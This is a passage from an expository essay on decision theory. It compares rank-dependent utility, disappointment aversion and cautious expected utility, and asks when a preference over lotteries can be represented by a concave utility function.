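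This V respects dominance. A lottery that dominates another gives at least as high a chance of reaching every payoff level, so each step up in payoff counts for at least as much, and at least one counts for more. V is also continuous at certainty, because w is continuous at 1. A 99 percent chance of 3,000 is worth 2,941, a 99.9 percent chance is worth 2,994, and the values approach 3,000 as the chance approaches 1.

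Fishburn credits Quiggin with the first axioms for this formula. Those axioms require w(½) to equal ½, which rules out the weights in the table, where w(½) is 1/3. Chew Soo Hong and Uzi Segal removed the restriction in 1984. Menahem Yaari later axiomatised the special case in which u(x) = x. There, multiplying every payoff by the same factor never changes a ranking, so an agent that takes 3,000 over B must also take a sure 3 over an 80 percent chance of 4. Fishburn finds this unattractive both as a description of how people choose and as a rule for how they should.

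Fishburn also objects to the axiom behind the general formula. Suppose someone values a coin flip between losing $1,000 and getting nothing at −$300, a coin flip between $2,000 and $2,002 at $2,001, and a coin flip between those two values at $600. With the same four amounts paired differently, this person values a coin flip between −$1,000 and $2,000 at $200, one between $0 and $2,002 at $900, and one between $200 and $900 at $450. Rank-dependent utility requires the final values, $600 and $450, to be equal whatever u and w are, because each of the four original amounts gets the same weight under both pairings. Fishburn thinks that careful people will sometimes have values like these, and that intuition gives the axiom little support. The example counts against this formula but not against continuity.

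### Buchak's normative version

Quiggin's theory takes probabilities as given. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak defends a version with subjective probabilities as an account of rational choice. On her view, an agent has to decide how much it values each outcome, how likely each outcome is, and how far it will accept a risk of something worse in exchange for a chance of something better. Two agents could value money in the same way and agree on all the odds, yet one might think it could better pursue its aims with a guaranteed moderate sum, while the other might think so of a small chance of a large sum. Under expected utility theory, only one way of making this tradeoff is rational. Buchak argues that the agent may choose its own, and she represents that choice by the weighting function, which she calls the risk function and writes as r.

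She identifies a question that utilities and probabilities alone do not settle, but her argument does not establish that every answer to it is rational. In the paper, she leaves open whether there are good arguments for the expected-utility answer. Much of the dispute over that answer concerns choices made over time.

For Buchak, a risk-averse agent has a convex risk function. An extra percentage point of probability matters more to the agent the more likely the outcome already is, so the agent likes to "get to certainty". Her sample function is r(p) = p², which makes a coin flip between $0 and $100 worth $25 if u is linear. This function can reproduce the choices in Maurice Allais's original 1953 problem. Most people prefer a sure $1 million to an 89 percent chance of $1 million with a 10 percent chance of $5 million, but prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of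 $1 million. If $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, the first pair of lotteries is worth 1 and 0.9901, and the second pair is worth 0.02 and 0.0121.

The same risk function fails on A to D. With u(0) = 0, an agent chooses A and D only if

w(0.8) < u(3,000)/u(4,000) < w(0.2)/w(0.25).

For w(p) = p/(2 − p), the two limits are 0.667 and 0.778, and a linear u gives a ratio of 0.75, which lies between them. For w(p) = p², both limits are 0.64, so no u can satisfy the condition. An agent with this risk function and a linear u takes A and then C. Convexity therefore does not guarantee the certainty effect in our example. The weight must also fall by a larger proportion when a chance drops from 1 to 0.8 than when it drops from 0.25 to 0.2.

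Buchak also allows an extreme risk function that is 0 for every probability below 1. An agent with this function considers only the lowest payoff. Its V jumps at certainty, because a 99.99 percent chance of 3,000 has the same value as getting nothing. V also respects dominance only weakly, since raising a payoff that is already above the minimum makes no difference. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, shows that a more general rule can incorporate this concern with the minimum if the weights range over an infinite interval, but that with any finite interval the rule adds nothing to Buchak's theory.

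### Disappointment aversion

The economist Faruk Gul had a different explanation for the choice of A and D. A sure outcome cannot disappoint, and an agent may care about that. Gul (1991), in *A Theory of Disappointment Aversion*, adds one number, β, to expected utility. An outcome disappoints the agent if its utility is below the value of the lottery as a whole, and elates the agent if its utility is above. Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues (2025), in *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles*, show that Gul's value is the unique number v at which expected elation equals 1 + β times expected disappointment:

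Σ p(x)[u(x) − v] over outcomes with u(x) > v = (1 + β) Σ p(x)[v − u(x)] over outcomes with u(x) < v.

The definition of v is implicit, because which outcomes disappoint depends on v. But raising v lowers elation and raises disappointment, so the two sides are equal at only one value of v. If β is 0, v is the expected utility. If β is positive, the agent is averse to disappointment, and Gul identifies this case with behaviour like that in Allais's problem.

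Let u(x) = x and β = 1, and consider a lottery that pays x with probability p and otherwise nothing. Then p(x − v) = 2(1 − p)v, so

v = px/(2 − p).

This is the rank-dependent formula from the table, so the four values are again 3,000, 2,667, 429 and 444. For B, winning exceeds 2,667 by 1,333 with probability 0.8, so the expected elation is 1,067. Losing falls short by 2,667 with probability 0.2, so the expected disappointment is 533, half as much. With a linear u, the agent prefers D to C at any β, and prefers A to B if β is above 1/3.

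For every β, Gul's function agrees on all two-outcome lotteries with rank-dependent utility for the weight w(p) = p/(1 + β(1 − p)). Fishburn's coin flips therefore count against Gul's theory as well. To tell the two theories apart we need at least three outcomes. Let E pay 4,000 with probability 0.2, 3,000 with probability 0.6 and nothing with probability 0.2. Its rank-dependent value is

3,000 × w(0.8) + 1,000 × w(0.2) = 2,000 + 111 = 2,111.

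In Gul's theory with β = 1, only the payoff of 0 is disappointing, so E's certainty equivalent v solves 0.2(4,000 − v) + 0.6(3,000 − v) = 0.4v, which gives v ≈ 2,167. Given a choice between E and a sure 2,150, the rank-dependent agent would take the sure amount and Gul's agent would take E.

Both agents give the outcome of nothing a weight of 1/3, but they divide the other two thirds differently. Gul's agent finds both 3,000 and 4,000 elating, so it divides the weight between them three to one, in line with their probabilities. The rank-dependent agent discounts the step from 3,000 to 4,000 again, because reaching the higher payoff is unlikely, and divides the weight five to one. For Gul's agent, the size of the top prize also affects which other payoffs are disappointing. If the top prize were above 9,000 instead of 4,000, the value of E would exceed 3,000, and 3,000 would become disappointing.

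Bellini and colleagues give an explicit version of the function. V is the lowest expected utility that an adversary could bring about by choosing any set of outcomes, multiplying their probabilities by 1 + β, and then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1. In E, the adversary gets 2,600 by doing nothing, 2,444 by doubling the chances of both 0 and 3,000, and 2,167 by doubling the chance of 0 alone. With a fixed number of outcomes, V is the smallest of finitely many continuous functions of the payoffs and probabilities, so it is continuous, including at certainty. V also respects dominance, because at any fixed v, moving to a dominating lottery raises expected elation or lowers expected disappointment, so the balance point moves up.

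### Cautious expected utility

A third agent likes certainty because it is unsure how cautious to be about money. The 2015 theory of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues starts from an axiom that David Dillenberger proposed in 2010, called negative certainty independence. For any lotteries p and q, any sure amount x and any λ from 0 to 1,

if p ≽ x, then λp + (1 − λ)q ≽ λx + (1 − λ)q.

In other words, if x is not preferred to p when x is certain, it cannot become preferred to p when mixing makes x uncertain. An agent that chooses B over A must therefore choose D over C. An agent that chooses A may choose either C or D, so the axiom permits the certainty effect (A and D) and forbids its opposite (B and C).

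The theory's formula uses a set W of continuous, strictly increasing utility functions. For each v in W, let c(p, v) be the certainty equivalent of p for an expected-utility maximiser with utility v, which means that c(p, v) = v⁻¹(Σ p(x)v(x)). Then

V(p) = inf c(p, v) over all v in W.

The infimum is the greatest number that does not exceed any of the certainty equivalents. If W is finite, it is the smallest of them. A sure 3,000 has a certainty equivalent of 3,000 under every utility function, so the agent's caution lowers only the value of risky lotteries. This is why the formula compares certainty equivalents. Fabio Maccheroni had earlier studied agents that take the lowest expected utility, but the utility functions of such an agent can assign different values to the same sure outcome, so certainty loses its special status.

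The example that puts B at about 2,904 uses two utility functions, u₁(x) = −exp(−0.0002x) and u₂(x) = x^0.8. The certainty equivalents are as follows:

| Lottery | Under u₁ | Under u₂ | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| B | 2,904 | 3,026 | 2,904 |
| C | 598 | 530 | 530 |
| D | 583 | 535 | 535 |

An agent using only u₁ would choose A and C, and one using only u₂ would choose B and D. The cautious agent chooses A and D because it evaluates B with u₁, and C and D with u₂. The two functions are equally cautious about small risks around 1,000. Below that, u₂ is more cautious, so the agent maximises the expectation of u₂ for lotteries with no payoff above 1,000. It prefers an 80 percent chance of 400 to a sure 300, and a 20 percent chance of 400 to a 25 percent chance of 300, so it shows no certainty effect here. By contrast, a rank-dependent agent that shows the effect in one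 range of payoffs will also show it in any other range, for some choice of lotteries.

An agent with several utility functions can still be an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. If every function in W were a power of x, the function with the lowest power would give the lowest certainty equivalent for every lottery, so it alone would determine the agent's choices.

### Why the axioms give this formula

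Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that preferences over lotteries on a bounded range of money can be represented by a continuous V of this form if and only if they are complete, transitive and continuous, rank larger sure amounts above smaller ones, and satisfy negative certainty independence.

1. Say that the agent confidently prefers p to q if it finds p at least as good as q, and still does so after we mix any third lottery into both in equal proportion. The agent above prefers A to B, but not confidently, because mixing in a payoff of 0 reverses the ranking.

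2. Confident preference satisfies independence, although it may leave many pairs of lotteries unranked. An earlier theorem gives a set W of continuous utility functions for any such ranking, such that the agent confidently prefers p to q exactly when every v in W gives p at least as high an expected utility as q. Since the agent confidently prefers larger sure amounts, we can choose strictly increasing functions.

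3. Every lottery p has a certainty equivalent x. This follows from continuity in the same way as solvability does, with sure amounts in place of mixtures.

4. The agent finds p at least as good as x, and negative certainty independence makes this preference confident. By step 2, every v in W gives p at least the utility of x, so no c(p, v) is below x.

5. Suppose that every c(p, v) were at least some amount y greater than x. Then the agent would confidently prefer p to y, and so would find p better than x. But p is exactly as good as x. The infimum of the c(p, v) is therefore x itself.

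For the converse, suppose that V(p) is at least x. Then every v in W gives p at least as much expected utility as x. Expected utility is linear in probabilities, so this remains true when p and x are each mixed with the same lottery in the same proportion, and negative certainty independence follows.

The proof also suggests how an agent might come to have these preferences. Suppose it starts with only its confident preferences and takes the sure amount whenever it cannot compare a lottery with a sure amount. If it also finds a certainty equivalent for every lottery, it ends up with exactly this V. An agent that cannot decide how much it dislikes risk therefore behaves like one with complete preferences and a taste for certainty.

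Every v in W is strictly increasing, so a dominating lottery has a higher certainty equivalent under every v, and the infimum cannot be lower. If W is finite, the infimum is strictly higher, and V is continuous because it is the smallest of finitely many continuous functions. If W is infinite, V can be discontinuous. For example, suppose W contains −exp(−nx) for every positive integer n. As n grows, these functions become more risk-averse, and the certainty equivalent of a lottery with finitely many outcomes falls towards its lowest payoff. V then equals that payoff, so it jumps at certainty. The theorem therefore has to require that V be continuous.

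We can learn W only gradually from observed choices. If an agent values B at 2,904, we can exclude every utility function that gives B a lower certainty equivalent, such as √x, which gives 2,560. Even a complete record of preferences does not determine a single set, because we can always add functions that never give the lowest certainty equivalent. However, there is a smallest set, which is unique once we normalise the functions and include all their averages and limits.

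### How the three functions are related

Gul's function with a positive β belongs to the cautious family. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva identify the utility functions in W in *An explicit representation for disappointment aversion and other betweenness preferences* (2020). When β = 1 and u(x) = x, W consists of one function for every amount z, with a slope of 1 up to z and ½ above it. The certainty equivalent of B is 2,800 if the function bends at 2,000 or at 3,000. The lowest certainty equivalent, 2,667, comes from the function that bends at 2,667.

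Their paper also uses confident preferences to measure u separately from β. Gul's agent with β = 1 prefers a sure 3,000 to any chance of 4,000 below about 86 percent, but keeps that preference under all mixing only if the chance is at most 75 percent. If we set u(0) = 0 and u(4,000) = 1, the 75 percent figure is u(3,000), and it would be the same for any other positive β. The 86 percent figure depends on both how the agent values money and how much it dislikes disappointment.

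Rank-dependent utility, by contrast, satisfies negative certainty independence only when it coincides with expected utility. The weights in the first table give an example of the violation. B is exactly as good as a sure 2,667, so by the axiom an even mixture of B and a sure 2,667 must be at least as good as 2,667. That mixture pays 4,000 with probability 0.4, 2,667 with probability 0.5 and nothing with probability 0.1. Its rank-dependent value is only 2,515, whereas Gul's agent values it at 2,667. Both agents favour certainty equally in all two-outcome lotteries, but the rank-dependent agent also dislikes mixing.

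### Smooth bends and kinks

A continuous V can fall gently or steeply as certainty disappears. The economist Mark Machina studied the gentle case in 1982. As Fishburn explains, Machina assumed that V is smooth, which means that near any lottery q it behaves almost like an expected utility:

V(p) − V(q) ≈ Σ [p(x) − q(x)] u(x; q),

with an error that shrinks faster than the distance between p and q. Machina called u(x; q) the local utility function at q. If it increases with x at every q, then V respects dominance. The agent uses nearly the same u for all lotteries close to q but may use a different one elsewhere, and Machina could therefore extend many results from expected utility theory to agents that violate independence.

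For an example, let V be the average of two certainty equivalents, one from u(x) = x and the other from u(x) = √x:

V(p) = ½ Σ p(x)x + ½ (Σ p(x)√x)².

This gives A 3,000, B 2,880, C 469 and D 480, so the agent again chooses A and D. With the payoffs fixed, V is a quadratic function of the probabilities and has no kinks. Differentiating it gives a local utility function of ½x + m√x, where m is the average of √x in the lottery q. Near A, m is about 55, and near C it is about 14. The cautious part, √x, therefore has much more weight near A, which is why the agent refuses B but accepts D. Machina hypothesised that local caution increases as lotteries improve. For lotteries over three outcomes, negative certainty independence instead implies that local caution is greatest for lotteries as good as getting the middle outcome for sure.

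Small bets show how steeply each V falls. The table shows the drop in V when an agent with a sure 3,000 must accept a coin flip that adds or subtracts a fixed stake.

| Function | Stake of 30 | Stake of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-dependent, w(p) = p/(2 − p) | 10 | 100 |
| Gul, β = 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Cautious, with u₁ and u₂ | 0.09 | 9 |
| Average of two certainty equivalents | 0.04 | 3.8 |

In the last two rows, a stake ten times as large costs about a hundred times as much, so the cost of a very small bet is negligible relative to the stake. A graph of V against the stake, with negative stakes for bets on the other side of the coin, has a rounded top at 0. In the first two rows, the cost is always a third of the stake, and the graph has a sharp corner at 0. Economists call this pattern first-order risk aversion. V is still continuous at the corner because the cost goes to zero with the stake.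 The cautious agent's graph has no corner because u₁ and u₂ are both smooth, while the graph for Gul's agent has one because that agent's set W includes a utility function that bends at exactly 3,000.

Kinks can explain why people refuse small bets but accept some large ones. Buchak cites a theorem of Matthew Rabin's about expected-utility maximisers with concave utility functions. If such an agent refuses, at every level of wealth, a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $110, it must also refuse a coin flip that risks losing $1,000, however large the possible gain. The rank-dependent agent in the table also refuses the first bet, because it values it at −$30, but it accepts a coin flip that risks $1,000 for any gain above $2,000.

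This explanation requires the rest of the agent's wealth to be certain. In Gul's theory, the corner appears only when a lottery's value equals one of its payoffs, because that payoff is then on the border between elation and disappointment. A sure outcome always meets this condition, but a risky one rarely does. Investors seldom compare lotteries that are close to certain, so *Generalized Disappointment Aversion and Asset Prices* extends Gul's axioms to allow first-order risk aversion away from certainty.

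### Continuous imitations of a jump

The agent that adds a bonus of 300 to sure outcomes has no continuous V. But for any finite list of choices, there is a continuous function that makes the same ones. Let s(p) be the standard deviation of a lottery's payoff, which is 0 for a sure outcome and positive for any other lottery. Choose a small positive number d and let

V(p) = expected money + 300 × max(0, 1 − s(p)/d).

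This function is continuous in payoffs and probabilities. A sure outcome gets the full bonus, and a lottery with a standard deviation of at least d gets none. B, C and D all have standard deviations above 1,000, so with d = 1,000 this V gives all four lotteries the same values as the agent with the jump does.

Suppose we add a 99 percent chance of 3,000 to the list. Its standard deviation is about 298, so we reduce d to 290 and the two functions agree again. They would still disagree about a 99.99 percent chance of 3,000. The agent with the continuous function values it at about 3,269 and prefers it to B, while the agent with the jump values it at 2,999.70 and prefers B. Reducing d to 29 restores the agreement. For any finite list, we can make the functions agree by setting d below the smallest standard deviation among the risky lotteries.

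This imitation is continuous, but it still violates dominance, as the bonus agent does. With d = 290, it assigns a higher value to a sure 3,000 than to a gamble with a 90 percent chance of 3,000 and a 10 percent chance of 4,000.

A continuous utility function can also imitate a jump without violating dominance. Suppose an agent has rank-dependent utility with u(x) = x, where w(p) is 0.9p for every p below 1 but w(1) is 1. The weight jumps at certainty, and the agent values A at 3,000, B at 2,880, C at 675 and D at 720. A second agent has the same u but a continuous w, which equals 0.9p up to p = 0.99 and then rises in a straight line to 1. The two agents agree about every lottery whose probabilities are whole percentages. They disagree about a 99.9 percent chance of 3,000, which is worth 2,697 to the first agent and 2,967 to the second, so only the second prefers it to B. If the final rise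 starts close enough to 1, they agree about this lottery as well. An experiment with finitely many choices can therefore show that V falls very steeply near certainty, but cannot establish that it jumps.

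## Liking or disliking mixtures, and whether the function can be concave

The rank-dependent agent, Gul's agent and the cautious agent all choose A over B and D over C, but they disagree about mixtures. Suppose an agent finds two lotteries equally good and may toss a coin to decide which one it gets. The coin toss is at least as good as either lottery if V is quasi-concave, and at most as good if V is quasi-convex. If V is both, the toss is exactly as good as either lottery, which is the betweenness axiom. All three are properties of the ranking itself, so rescaling V cannot change an agent's attitude to mixing. *The quasi-convex Rockafellar theorem* (2026) notes, for example, that every function that represents a quasi-convex ranking is quasi-convex.

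### Certainty and mixing on the same triangle

A preference for certainty is a separate matter, as one can see by joining the lotteries that tie in the triangle of 0, 3,000 and 4,000. For Gul's agent with u(x) = x and β = 1, the ties form straight lines. On the line of lotteries worth v, for v up to 3,000, the agent will give up one percentage point of 3,000 in return for

(3,000 + v)/(4,000 + v)

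percentage points of 4,000. This rate is 0.75 near the bottom of the triangle and about 0.86 on the line through A. Moving from A to B, or from C to D, offers 0.8 points of 4,000 for each point of 3,000. That is too little at A and enough at C, so the agent chooses A and D.

The certainty effect therefore comes from differences in slope between indifference curves, while the attitude to mixing depends on whether each curve is straight. *Representation of Quasi-Monotone Functionals by Families of Separating Hyperplanes* (2015) shows that a continuous function is both quasi-concave and quasi-convex exactly when its level sets are convex, meaning that any mixture of equally good lotteries is as good as they are. Independence also requires the curves to be parallel.

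### Three agents, three attitudes

The rank-dependent agent with a convex w dislikes mixtures. List all the payoffs that occur in p or q, and let Pᵢ and Qᵢ be the chances of getting at least the i-th payoff. In the mixture this chance is λPᵢ + (1 − λ)Qᵢ. Since w is convex,

w(λPᵢ + (1 − λ)Qᵢ) ≤ λw(Pᵢ) + (1 − λ)w(Qᵢ).

If we multiply by the steps in utility, which are never negative, and add up, we get V(λp + (1 − λ)q) ≤ λV(p) + (1 − λ)V(q). The right-hand side is at most the larger of V(p) and V(q), so V is quasi-convex.

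The converse also holds. Yang (2020), in *Risk and Welfare*, proves that if at least three outcomes differ in value, a rank-dependent agent never gains from mixing if and only if w is convex. The proof does not assume that u or w is continuous. The theorem also applies to a model by Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, in which an agent compares each outcome with the others it might have received. In one version of that model, the agent is loss-averse if and only if the equivalent rank-dependent agent has a convex w, so a loss-averse agent dislikes mixtures.

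A person can dislike mixing probabilities and still like averaging payoffs. Suppose one bet pays 3,000 on heads and another pays 3,000 on tails of the same coin. With w(p) = p/(2 − p) and linear u, each bet is worth 1,000. A half share in both pays 1,500 for sure. Choosing between the bets by a second coin toss still leaves an even chance of 3,000, worth 1,000. Yang shows that when u is linear, liking averaged payoffs and disliking mixed probabilities are the same condition.

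For Gul's agent, let F(p, v) be expected elation minus (1 + β) times expected disappointment when the reference value is v. V(p) is the v at which F(p, v) = 0. For fixed v, F is linear in probabilities. So if V(p) = V(q) = v, then F is zero at v for every mixture of p and q, and every mixture has value v. If instead V(p) > V(q), then at v = V(q), F is positive for p and zero for q. It is therefore positive for any mixture containing some p, so the mixture is better than q. The same argument at v = V(p) shows that a mixture containing some q is worse than p.

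The cautious agent weakly likes mixtures, meaning that it never ranks a mixture of p and q below the worse of the two. For each v in its set W, the certainty equivalent c(p, v) is an increasing function of an expected utility, so the certainty equivalent of the mixture is at least the smaller of c(p, v) and c(q, v). Since V is the infimum of these certainty equivalents over W, this is at least the smaller of V(p) and V(q). The bound holds for every v in W, so it also holds for the infimum, which is the value of V at the mixture.

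A mixture can be strictly better than both its parts. Take the agent with u₁(x) = −exp(−0.0002x) and u₂(x) = x^0.8, and compare D with a 10 percent chance of 20,000:

| Lottery | Under u₁ | Under u₂ | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 583 | 535 | 535 |
| 10 percent chance of 20,000 | 517 | 1,125 | 517 |
| Even mixture of the two | 550 | 819 | 550 |

The agent judges D by u₂ and the long shot by u₁. Mixing the two hedges against the agent's uncertainty about how cautious to be. According to Yang, experiments more commonly find that people dislike mixtures, which favours the rank-dependent model on this point.

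### Garrabrant's axioms again

These differences determine which agents satisfy Garrabrant's axioms A1 to A5. The rank-dependent agent fails A4 because it ranks an even mixture of B and a sure 2,667 below both. It also fails A5 because it prefers a sure 2,668 to B but ranks a mixture of the two below B.

A cautious agent with finitely many utility functions satisfies A1 to A5. Its V is continuous, which gives A1 to A3, and quasi-concave, which gives A4. For A5, suppose p is better than q. For every v in W, c(p, v) is at least V(p), which is above V(q), and c(q, v) is at least V(q). Any mixture of p and q that gives p positive weight therefore has a certainty equivalent strictly above V(q) under every v. Since W is finite, the smallest of these certainty equivalents is also above V(q). This last step can fail when W is infinite. For example, if W makes V equal to the lowest payoff, a 99 percent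 chance of 3,000 with a 1 percent chance of 0 is no better than a sure 0.

Gul's agent also satisfies A4 and A5, because the strict form of betweenness just proved implies both. So Garrabrant's axioms are compatible with the certainty effect, even though they exclude a jump in favour of certainty.

### Why ask for concavity

Garrabrant wanted V to be concave as well as quasi-concave, so that a mixture is worth at least the weighted average of its parts. Unlike quasi-concavity, concavity depends on the numbers V assigns, not only on how it ranks the options. Cubing a concave function preserves its ranking, but the result need not be concave, so the question is whether at least one function that represents the ranking is concave.

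A concave, continuous V on lotteries over finitely many outcomes is a lower envelope of expected utilities:

V(p) = inf Σ p(x)w(x) over all w in some set W.

The agent then behaves as if it evaluated each lottery by the least favourable of several ordinary utility functions. If one of these functions gives the lowest value at p, it also shows how the agent weighs small changes near p. A quasi-concave V need not have this form. The cautious agent uses the lowest certainty equivalent, which is usually not linear in probabilities. Concavity is also useful in practice because it lets economists apply Lagrange's multiplier rule, the standard method of optimising under constraints, as Hosoya (2021) points out in *An Axiom for Concavifiable Preferences in View of Alt's Theory*.

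The preferences of the cautious agent with u₁ and u₂ can be represented by a concave function, although the agent's certainty equivalents are not concave before rescaling. Let f(x) be x^0.8 up to 1,000, and above that a stretched and shifted copy of u₁ that continues with the same value and slope. At every amount, f represents at least as much caution as either u₁ or u₂, so f(c(p, u₁)) is a concave function of the expectation of u₁, and likewise for u₂. The rescaled function f(V(p)) is the smaller of these two concave functions, so it is also concave.

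### Garrabrant's counterexample

Every agent with a concave V satisfies A4 and A5. Garrabrant had hoped the converse was true, but found in the discussion of his *concave utility question* that it is false. James Payor had suggested an agent that is indifferent among all lotteries with at most an even chance of X, and above that prefers more X. No concave function can represent this agent, because a concave function cannot be flat and then rise. But the agent is not a counterexample to the converse, because it violates A5 by being indifferent to a little X mixed into a lottery that has none.

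Garrabrant's own example also uses two outcomes, so that a lottery is a number x from 0 to 1. The agent ranks lotteries by

u(x) = 1/2 − (x − 1/3)³(x − 2/3).

This function rises until x = 7/12 and then falls. Because it is continuous and has a single peak and no flat stretches, the ranking satisfies A1 to A5. It also satisfies B2, the axiom that there is a lottery strictly between any two that differ in value. But the function is not concave, because its slope is zero at x = 1/3 and it keeps rising after that, whereas a concave function cannot rise again once its slope reaches zero.

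Any other function for the same ranking is f(u(x)) for some increasing f. Its slope at 1/3 is the slope of f at 1/2 times the slope of u at 1/3, which is zero. The product is therefore zero if f has a finite slope at 1/2, and a zero slope would rule out concavity. So f must be infinitely steep at 1/2, as Garrabrant's candidate f(z) = ∛(z − 1/2) is. But u(2/3) is also 1/2, and u is falling at an ordinary rate there, so the same f makes the curve fall vertically at 2/3 and then less steeply. The curve is therefore not concave, because a concave function that is falling must keep falling at least as fast.

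Garrabrant calls his argument sketchy, but one can complete it without assuming that f is smooth. Moving 0.01 below 1/3 lowers u by about 0.00000034. On the other side of the peak, moving only about 0.000009 beyond 2/3, roughly a thousandth as far, lowers u by the same amount. Whatever f is, it changes both values by the same amount, so the average slope on the right is about a thousand times as steep as on the left. As the step on the left shrinks, this ratio grows without limit. The slope on the left cannot shrink to zero, because a concave function must be at least as steep there as it is between 1/3 and the peak. The slope on the right would therefore have to be infinite, and the function would have to keep falling at that rate all the way to x = 1, which is impossible.

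The single peak in the middle is essential. If an agent with two outcomes always prefers more of one of them, then x, which is linear, represents its preferences.

### Disappointment aversion has no concave V

Garrabrant's agent is rather contrived, but Gul's agent shows the same failure with ordinary preferences over money. When β = 1, the lotteries worth 1,000 lie on a line from a 40 percent chance of 4,000 to a 50 percent chance of 3,000. Moving one percentage point of probability from a payoff of 0 to a payoff of 4,000 raises V by about 31 at the first end and about 34 at the second.

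If a concave function is constant along a line segment, then in any given direction it rises at the same rate from every point inside the segment. Suppose it rose faster from x than from y. We could then mix a point slightly above x with a point on the segment beyond y to get a point just above y. By concavity, this mixture would have to be worth more than the slower rate at y allows. Rescaling V multiplies all the rates along a line by the same factor, so it cannot make unequal rates equal. Gul's agent therefore has no concave V for any positive β. Philip Reny published a short proof in 2013 that covers all functions whose indifference lines are straight but not all parallel.

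The method that worked for u₁ and u₂ fails here because Gul's set W contains, for every amount z, a function whose slope halves at z. A function f as concave as all of them would have to halve its slope at every amount, which is impossible for an increasing function.

### What a concave representation requires

In *Least concave utility functions*, which dates from 1976, Debreu (2013) credits Bruno de Finetti with first raising and answering the question of concave representation, in 1949. Werner Fenchel studied it further in the 1950s, and Yakar Kannai in the 1970s. Their work concerns convex preferences in general, such as those over bundles of goods, but lotteries over finitely many outcomes also form a convex set.

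Whether a quasi-concave V can be rescaled to be concave depends on how closely its indifference curves are packed. A rescaling changes the utility gap between two neighbouring curves by the same factor along their whole length. Making V concave in one place may therefore make it too steep elsewhere on the same curves, requiring a further correction. A concave V exists only if these corrections do not build up without limit. Kannai stated the condition in three forms, one without derivatives, one with first derivatives and one with second derivatives. Hosoya complains that all three are too complicated to interpret in economic terms, and that it is hard even to check whether a given preference meets them.

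Connell and Rasmusen (2012), in *Concavifying the Quasiconcave*, show that a rescaling can make a function strictly concave, so that a mixture's value always exceeds the weighted average of the values of the things mixed, if and only if the function meets two conditions. It must be strictly quasi-concave, except perhaps for a flat stretch at its maximum, and it must belong to a certain regularity class. Garrabrant's u is strictly quasi-concave, so it must fall outside the regularity class. Gul's V fails the first condition because its indifference lines are straight. Smoothness does not guarantee that a suitable rescaling exists. *A note on quasi-convex functions* (2017) constructs a smooth quasi-convex function of three variables that no smooth, strictly monotone rescaling makes convex, even within a small ball. Its negative is a quasi-concave function that no such rescaling makes concave.

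Kannai's *Non-standard concave utility functions* (1992) avoids the difficulty by letting utility take values in an extension of the real numbers that contains infinitely large and infinitely small quantities. It shows that, with a suitable extension, every reasonable preference of this kind has a concave utility function.

Another way is to start with more than a ranking. Garrabrant remarked that concavity "feels like it really needs more structure", and Hosoya adds some by assuming that the agent can also compare improvements, for instance that going from p to q is a bigger improvement than going from r to s. Under suitable axioms, a continuous utility function represents these comparisons by differences in utility, and it is unique up to a positive affine transformation. Hosoya proves that this function is concave exactly when, for any p and q with m halfway between them, going from p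 to m is at least as great an improvement as going from m to q. This condition is easy to understand, but it requires information that choices between lotteries do not reveal.

Debreu showed that if a ranking has a concave V, it has a least concave one, and every other concave V is a concave function of it. The least concave V is unique up to a positive affine transformation. For an expected-utility maximiser, it is expected utility itself, so Debreu's result extends to some agents that violate independence the uniqueness that von Neumann and Morgenstern obtained by assuming it.

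### An infimum that no utility function attains

The formula for a concave V contains an infimum, which cannot always be replaced by a minimum. Fabio Maccheroni's 2002 theorem for concave functions uses a minimum, and Mark Machina's 1984 theorem for convex functions uses a maximum where a supremum is needed. *On Concave Functions over Lotteries* (Corrao, Fudenberg and Levine, 2023) shows that both theorems are wrong as stated.

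Machina studied an agent that chooses a lottery and then must act before learning the outcome. If the agent maximises expected utility over outcomes and actions together, the value of a lottery is the highest expected utility the agent can get from any action, which is a convex function of the probabilities. Such an agent has a practical reason to dislike mixtures, since it must plan for more possibilities when it faces one. Machina claimed that every continuous convex V arises in this way, with a best action for every lottery. Maccheroni claimed that if an agent's V is continuous and concave, and the agent satisfies independence for mixtures with the best outcome, then it evaluates each lottery by the lowest expected utility in some set.

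Entropy shows what can go wrong. In an earlier version of the note by Corrao and colleagues, a lottery gives one outcome with probability p and another with probability 1 − p, and its value is

V(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

This function is continuous and concave, with V = 0 at both sure outcomes. For any r strictly between 0 and 1, giving the two outcomes utilities −log r and −log(1 − r) produces an expected utility that touches V at p = r and is above it everywhere else. At p = 0, this expected utility is about 0.01 when r is 0.01 and about 0.0001 when r is 0.0001. As r approaches 0, it gets arbitrarily close to V(0) = 0 but never reaches it, while the utility of the first outcome grows without bound, from 4.6 to 9.2 in these two examples. V is infinitely steep at p = 0, so any expected utility that equals V there falls below it elsewhere.

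Entropy alone is not a counterexample to a claim about preferences, because we can rescale it without changing the ranking. The function p(1 − p) ranks two-outcome lotteries in the same way and has finite slopes, so it is a minimum of expected utilities. Corrao and colleagues therefore use three outcomes and construct a ranking for which no rescaling gives such a minimum.

A lottery gives outcomes Y and Z with chances p and q, and the best outcome, X, with the remaining probability. Plotted by p and q, the lotteries form a triangle with a sure X at the corner where p and q are both 0. A circle inside the triangle touches the two edges that meet at X. The far side of the circle from X, between the two points of contact, is one indifference curve, and together with the edges it looks like a snow cone with its tip at X. The other curves are copies of this one, scaled towards or away from X.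 V is 0 at X and −1 on the original curve, and along every straight line from X it changes in proportion to the distance from X. It is continuous and concave, and it satisfies independence for mixtures with X, so it meets all of Maccheroni's axioms.

Suppose the circle has radius 1/4, so that it touches an edge at the lottery that gives Z with probability 0.25 and X otherwise. If the chance of Z rises to 0.26, a chance of Y of only about 0.0002 makes up for it, with both increases taken from X. As the changes get smaller, the ratio of added Z to the Y needed to offset it grows without limit, because the circle is tangent to the edge. An expected utility that touched V here would therefore have to be constant along the whole edge, but the agent strictly prefers less Z along that edge. So no expected utility can attain the minimum at this lottery, whichever concave function represents the ranking.

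V is an infimum of expected utilities exactly when it is concave and upper semi-continuous. Upper semi-continuity means that V's value at a limit is never below the limit of its values. With finitely many outcomes, these two conditions make V continuous. The infimum is a minimum at every lottery only if V also has a supporting expected utility at each lottery, meaning one that equals V there and is nowhere below it.

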